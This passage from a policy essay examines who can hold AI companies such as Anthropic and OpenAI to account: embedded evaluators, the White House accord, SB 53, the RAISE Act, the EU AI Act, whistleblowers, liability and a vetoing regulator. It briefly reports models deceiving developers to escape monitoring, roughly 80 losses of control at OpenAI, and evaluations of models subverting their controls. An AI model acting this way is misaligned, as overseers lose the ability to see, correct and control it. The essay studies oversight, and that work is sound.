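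For example, the stroke firm could set up an appeals panel of retired judges. A rejected hospital could present its case, the panel would explain its ruling, and the firm would probably allocate its software better. But if the hospital asked why the firm was entitled to decide which hospitals get the software, the panel could not answer, because its own authority would come from the firm.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that the people under a power widely believe it is exercised rightfully, whether or not its holder has the right to exercise it. He cites research in which respondents in China rated even the censorship of online speech as more legitimate when it followed legal forms, without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. If procedure alone can win acceptance for censorship, acceptance is poor evidence that a power is rightful. Abiri recognises this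 danger, citing the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that organisations can win deference by displaying policies, training and review boards that change little in practice.

He proposes that important AI systems follow rules that a legislature, a regulator or a representative group of citizens has adopted in public, with published reasons and a procedure for amending them. People affected by a decision could get an impartial review, and the company could not choose which cases the reviewers heard or withhold the records they needed. Anthropic could still train a model on a written constitution, but the company would no longer write that constitution itself.

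Public authorship is also risky, because a government that wanted to keep power illegally would have a strong reason to delete the rule against helping it do so. In that case, people might be safer if a private company had written the constitution and the government could not easily change it. Abiri partly anticipates this by requiring credible representation, open proceedings and real review, but those conditions are most likely to fail when a government is trying to escape the checks on its power. A publicly written constitution might therefore need protection from ministers, as national constitutions do, as well as from company executives.

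### The case for self-binding

A company can fairly reply that it has to release models before legislators have decided how to control them. Until they do, the alternative to a trust or a safety committee may be a chief executive with no supervision. An imperfect board can still ask awkward questions. Employees can cite a published rule when they object, and journalists can compare it with the company's conduct.

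Voluntary checks can also become compulsory. When the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI in 2025, they took the company's existing safety committee, wrote its powers into an agreement and made it harder to abolish. A legislature could do something similar with Anthropic's trust or with the companies' risk reports. Without these voluntary checks, officials would know less about what to require.

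The main objection to internal checks is that a weak check may persuade legislators that they don't need a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsupervised company would make one seriously harmful decision a year. Its own safeguards would prevent 30% of these, and a law that replaced them would prevent 80%. If the law arrives after five years, the company would make six such decisions in ten years without safeguards, or 4.5 if it had them until the law arrived. The safeguards would stop being worthwhile only if they delayed the law by more than three years. Even weak safeguards are therefore usually better than nothing, unless they also help the company delay regulation for a long time.

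That is a reason for outsiders to examine what a company lobbies for as well as how it governs itself. Anthropic could also strengthen its arrangement without waiting for Congress by publishing the trust agreement, including the majority needed to override the trustees, and requiring that majority to come from shareholders other than the founders.

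## Which outside checks do critics ask for, and which exist?

Critics of the AI companies want outsiders to operate checks themselves. If Anthropic published its trust agreement in full, outsiders would only know more about a check that someone else operates. The critics' proposals range from giving independent researchers a desk at the company to asking the public's permission before anyone builds the technology. Some of the milder checks existed by late 2026.

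### Seven ways to hold a company to account

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, asked how anyone could hold bodies such as the World Bank to account without a world electorate to vote them out. They identified seven mechanisms already in use. The last column applies their list to an AI company.

| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | Can it reach an AI company? |
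|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | It reaches the staff, and the chief executive if the board is willing |
| Supervisory | An organisation with authority over another | Yes, if a government creates a supervisor |
| Fiscal | Funders who can withhold money | Weakly, since most funders want growth |
| Legal | Courts | Yes, where a law covers the conduct |
| Market | Investors and customers | Partly, while customers have alternatives |
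| Peer | Similar organisations | Partly, through rivals and outside researchers |
| Public reputational | Anyone who hears about it | Yes, but the effect is diffuse |

Only supervision and law can make a company do something against its will and its commercial interest, and both depend on a state.

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which always works after the fact, from checks and balances, which require someone else's agreement before a decision takes effect. Impeachment is a form of accountability, while a presidential veto is a check. People have reason to want both when harm could be irreversible.

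People also disagree about who is entitled to hold an organisation to account. World Bank officials say the Bank answers to the states that gave it its powers, but campaigners want it to answer to the people its policies affect. The same disagreement arises over AI companies. Anthropic answers to its shareholders and to American law, but that does little to help a German hospital that can't get the company's model.

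### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety research could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the companies would need an exemption from American antitrust law before they could agree to slow down.

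Evaluators test what a model can do, or whether a company follows its own safety rules. Embedded evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could question staff and watch a model's training. Amodei conceded that although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access.

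Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may then object publicly without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

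OpenAI announced a more limited pilot on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo's team is contacted by an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

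In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilot but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most candid evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still say so.

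Both companies had wanted more control than this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and it had apparently softened its position by 8 October.

Under the definition of accountability, embedded evaluators can question a company and judge it, but bad publicity is the only consequence they can impose. The company invited them and can stop doing so. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. American bank regulators have a legal right to examine a bank. They can also remove its managers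 and order it to stop a dangerous practice, which METR can't do.

Strong oversight powers achieve little if regulators don't use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make it fix them in time.

The science of evaluating models is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. An honest evaluator could therefore approve a dangerous model. This is part of the case for embedding evaluators in the company, where they can also examine how it trained the model and whether anyone would notice if the model misbehaved.

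### Who pays the evaluator?

The most common objection to outside evaluators is that the industry will capture them. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially, a standard Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

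METR is more independent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can lose interest. METR also now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both.

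An independent overseer can also be wrong. Grant and Keohane recall that in 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump a disused oil installation at sea, alleging it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount. An outside certification body then broadly confirmed Shell's figure. A company under evaluation should be able to ask for a second opinion, provided it can't use the request to delay publication indefinitely.

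Good evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories polluted less.

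A public fund for AI evaluators could work in a similar way, collecting a levy from every developer and choosing who inspects whom. Companies would then have to give inspectors they hadn't chosen access to their most valuable secrets. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than the experiment's readings, since anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again.

### A promise at the White House

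On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

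The accord mainly adds to what Grant and Keohane call reputational accountability. A journalist can now ask Meta who its auditor is, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its pilot. But a signatory can choose a lenient auditor, and no law penalises a signatory for not having one at all. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

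### What American states can demand

State laws go further because a company can't opt out of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about nine minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion a year.

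SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only under further conditions. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to report many of its roughly 80 losses of control.

SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking its own published plan, which makes a company's promises harder to ignore. But the company writes the plan and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. A developer that candidly published a reckless plan and followed it could comply with much of the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. A critic quoted in his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* calls the SB 53 framework weaker and says it doesn't bind what the company does with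 models internally.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations, the governor and legislature removed that ban, which was the part of the bill closest to a veto over releases.

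Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, adds outside audits to the disclosure approach. California legislators have considered who should be allowed to audit. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. The original SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. These organisations could hire experts faster than a government department can. But if several of them compete for developers' business, the most lenient may win it, and the defence would then protect a company from lawsuits by people it had harmed.

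### What Brussels can do

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.8 billion. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

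The Commission can act on its own initiative, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. Firms that build products on a model can also complain to the Commission about the model's developer. The stroke firm, for example, could do so if its software ran on someone else's model.

These powers also address the objection about secrecy. METR has to leave some evidence out of its reports, so readers can't always check its conclusions. Commission officials can examine the same kind of evidence under a legal duty of confidentiality and act on it. The public still has to trust them, but unlike a company's chosen reviewers, these officials must defend their decisions in court.

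The Commission is weaker on expertise, because its AI Office was struggling to hire in the spring. It could pay technical staff far more than other civil servants, but this would cause resentment and still might not match the companies' salaries. It could also hire the evaluators who already work inside the companies, but it would then rely on the same few people's judgement. Its authority over models that companies use only internally is also uncertain.

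### People who speak up

Employees often tell outside bodies where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, so the dismissals may have discouraged others from speaking, whatever OpenAI's reason was.

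SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have no protection under the law. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though what an employee finds alarming may not be a breach.

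A legislature could close the gap by also protecting employees who share concerns with approved evaluators. An employee with a grudge might then pass on trade secrets under the pretext of safety, but the risk is small if the evaluators are bound to secrecy.

### Lawsuits

People injured by an AI system may be able to sue its developer. From 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules will treat software as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court may presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

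Amodei wants American companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. He also thinks liability isn't enough on its own, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion is considering a launch with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it could expect to profit from any launch that earned more than that. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, though no insurer could cover the largest ones.

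### A regulator that can say no

Amodei has moved towards supporting the check that critics most want, a government agency with a veto. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he called earlier in 2026 for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. Under his proposal, an agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

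In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also govern the pace of progress generally and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. thezvi supports most of this but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough.

The FAA is a more cautionary model than Amodei may have intended. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of its inspection work, and a congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that this had weakened its oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Relying on a company's expertise can therefore weaken even an official regulator. But the FAA did eventually ground the plane for 20 months, and a purely voluntary scheme could not have imposed that on Boeing.

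An agency that can block a model can also punish a company that has annoyed the president. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic makes this danger more than theoretical. The usual safeguards are published criteria, a technical body that ministers can't instruct, written reasons and a right of appeal, but each slows the agency down. A law could let the agency suspend a model for, say, 14 days and require a judge to approve anything longer, which would limit both the delay and the damage from an abusive order.

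Setting a very high standard of proof also protects companies, but it has greater drawbacks. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought it would override significant parts of state law and make it enormously difficult for the executive branch to block a company's systems, according to thezvi's list of his criticisms. In later proposals, Amodei opposes broad limits on state law. He has good reason to fear arbitrary government, but he also runs a company that a government agency might want to stop.

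Waiting for a perfect agency is risky too. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that if AI starts to speed up AI research, a company with a few months' lead could pull far ahead of its rivals. Governments might then have to rely on that company's own AI to check its AI. The post suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would verify both.

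The first rule would also narrow the gap in European law, since a model on sale in the EU falls under the AI Act. But it would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April, including attackers, or to stop using it. Requiring developers to show internal models to a regulator would give the public most of the same protection without the danger of attackers getting the model.

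### Several governments, or the public first

If several democracies supervised a company together, as Amodei suggested to CBS, how they voted would matter more than how many there were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three governments judge independently, and that each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse its authority over the company and an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and acting on it.

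| Who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 10% | 80% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

A majority rule would prevent more misuse and miss fewer dangers than a single government would, while unanimity would prevent nearly all misuse but miss about half the dangers. Real allies share intelligence and political pressures, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent and the gains would be smaller.

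Grant and Keohane's work suggests that international bodies answer mainly to powerful states, and that informal cooperation between governments can turn into collusion against outsiders. A council of rich democracies might therefore supervise Anthropic well and still ignore people in other countries. Amodei also said that joint governance would be "the work of years", but he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive much sooner. If it does, joint governance would come too late to be the first check.

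Obsolete argues that all these proposals skip the question of whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. A legitimate democratic process would begin there, it says, but Amodei has in effect made that decision for everyone. It suggests that a citizens' assembly or a referendum could decide whether to allow recursive self-improvement, and doubts that any public would agree to it.

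A referendum is the only proposal that addresses how the companies came to hold their power. Its main difficulty is that it binds only one country. If Americans voted to stop and China continued, Americans would have to live with the result despite having refused their consent. A vote would also provide no supervision of the project it authorised, so a company that won would need a regulator as much as before. A vote on self-improvement alone would be easier to hold and enforce, but it would leave most of the companies' present power untouched.

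### How the checks compare

| Check | May demand information | Judges independently | Can punish | Can stop a model or remove the controller | In force now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Within agreed limits | Yes | Only by publishing | No | Yes, by agreement |
| OpenAI's pilot | Within narrower limits | Yes | Only by publishing | No | Yes, as a trial |
| White House Accord | No | Through an auditor the company picks | No | No | Yes, but voluntary |
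| California's SB 53 | Set reports | On compliance, not safety | Up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Set reports | On compliance, not safety | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | No | From January 2027 |
| Audits required by law | Yes | If the company can't choose the auditor | Depends on the law | Not usually | No federal requirement |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover | Can withdraw a model in the EU | Since August 2026 |
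| Whistleblower protection | No, but staff can volunteer it | No | For retaliation | No | For some employees |
| Lawsuits | Once a case begins | Yes | Damages | Sometimes, by court order | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed agency | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law | Can block or withdraw a model | No |
| Joint oversight by democracies | Depends on the treaty | Yes | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | No |
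| Public consent | No | Voters decide | No | Can prevent a project | No |

### The smallest set that would be enough

A single regulator would make a company's control accountable if the company couldn't get rid of it and if it had a legal right to see internal models and records, its own staff or evaluators to assess them, and the power to impose penalties large enough to matter. It should also be able to suspend a model before anyone is hurt, since some of the harm would be irreversible. A court would have to be able to overrule the regulator, or the regulator would be unaccountable too. Evaluators and protected whistleblowers aren't strictly part of this minimum, but without them the regulator would depend heavily on what the company chose to show it.

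The Commission has nearly all of these powers in law for models on sale in Europe. It lacks clear authority over models that companies use only in their own laboratories, and it may not have enough skilled staff to use the authority it has.

In the United States, state laws on frontier models let officials demand reports and punish companies for false or missing ones. No federal agency has a standing duty to judge whether a frontier model is too dangerous and to stop it under published criteria. The government did restrict Anthropic's models in June, but it used export controls, which Congress designed to keep technology from foreigners, not to protect Americans from a developer's mistakes. A hospital in Kenya that relies on Claude cannot appeal to the Commission or to an American agency. Kenya's government can fine Anthropic or ban its model, but it would find it very hard to make the company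 open its laboratory to inspection.
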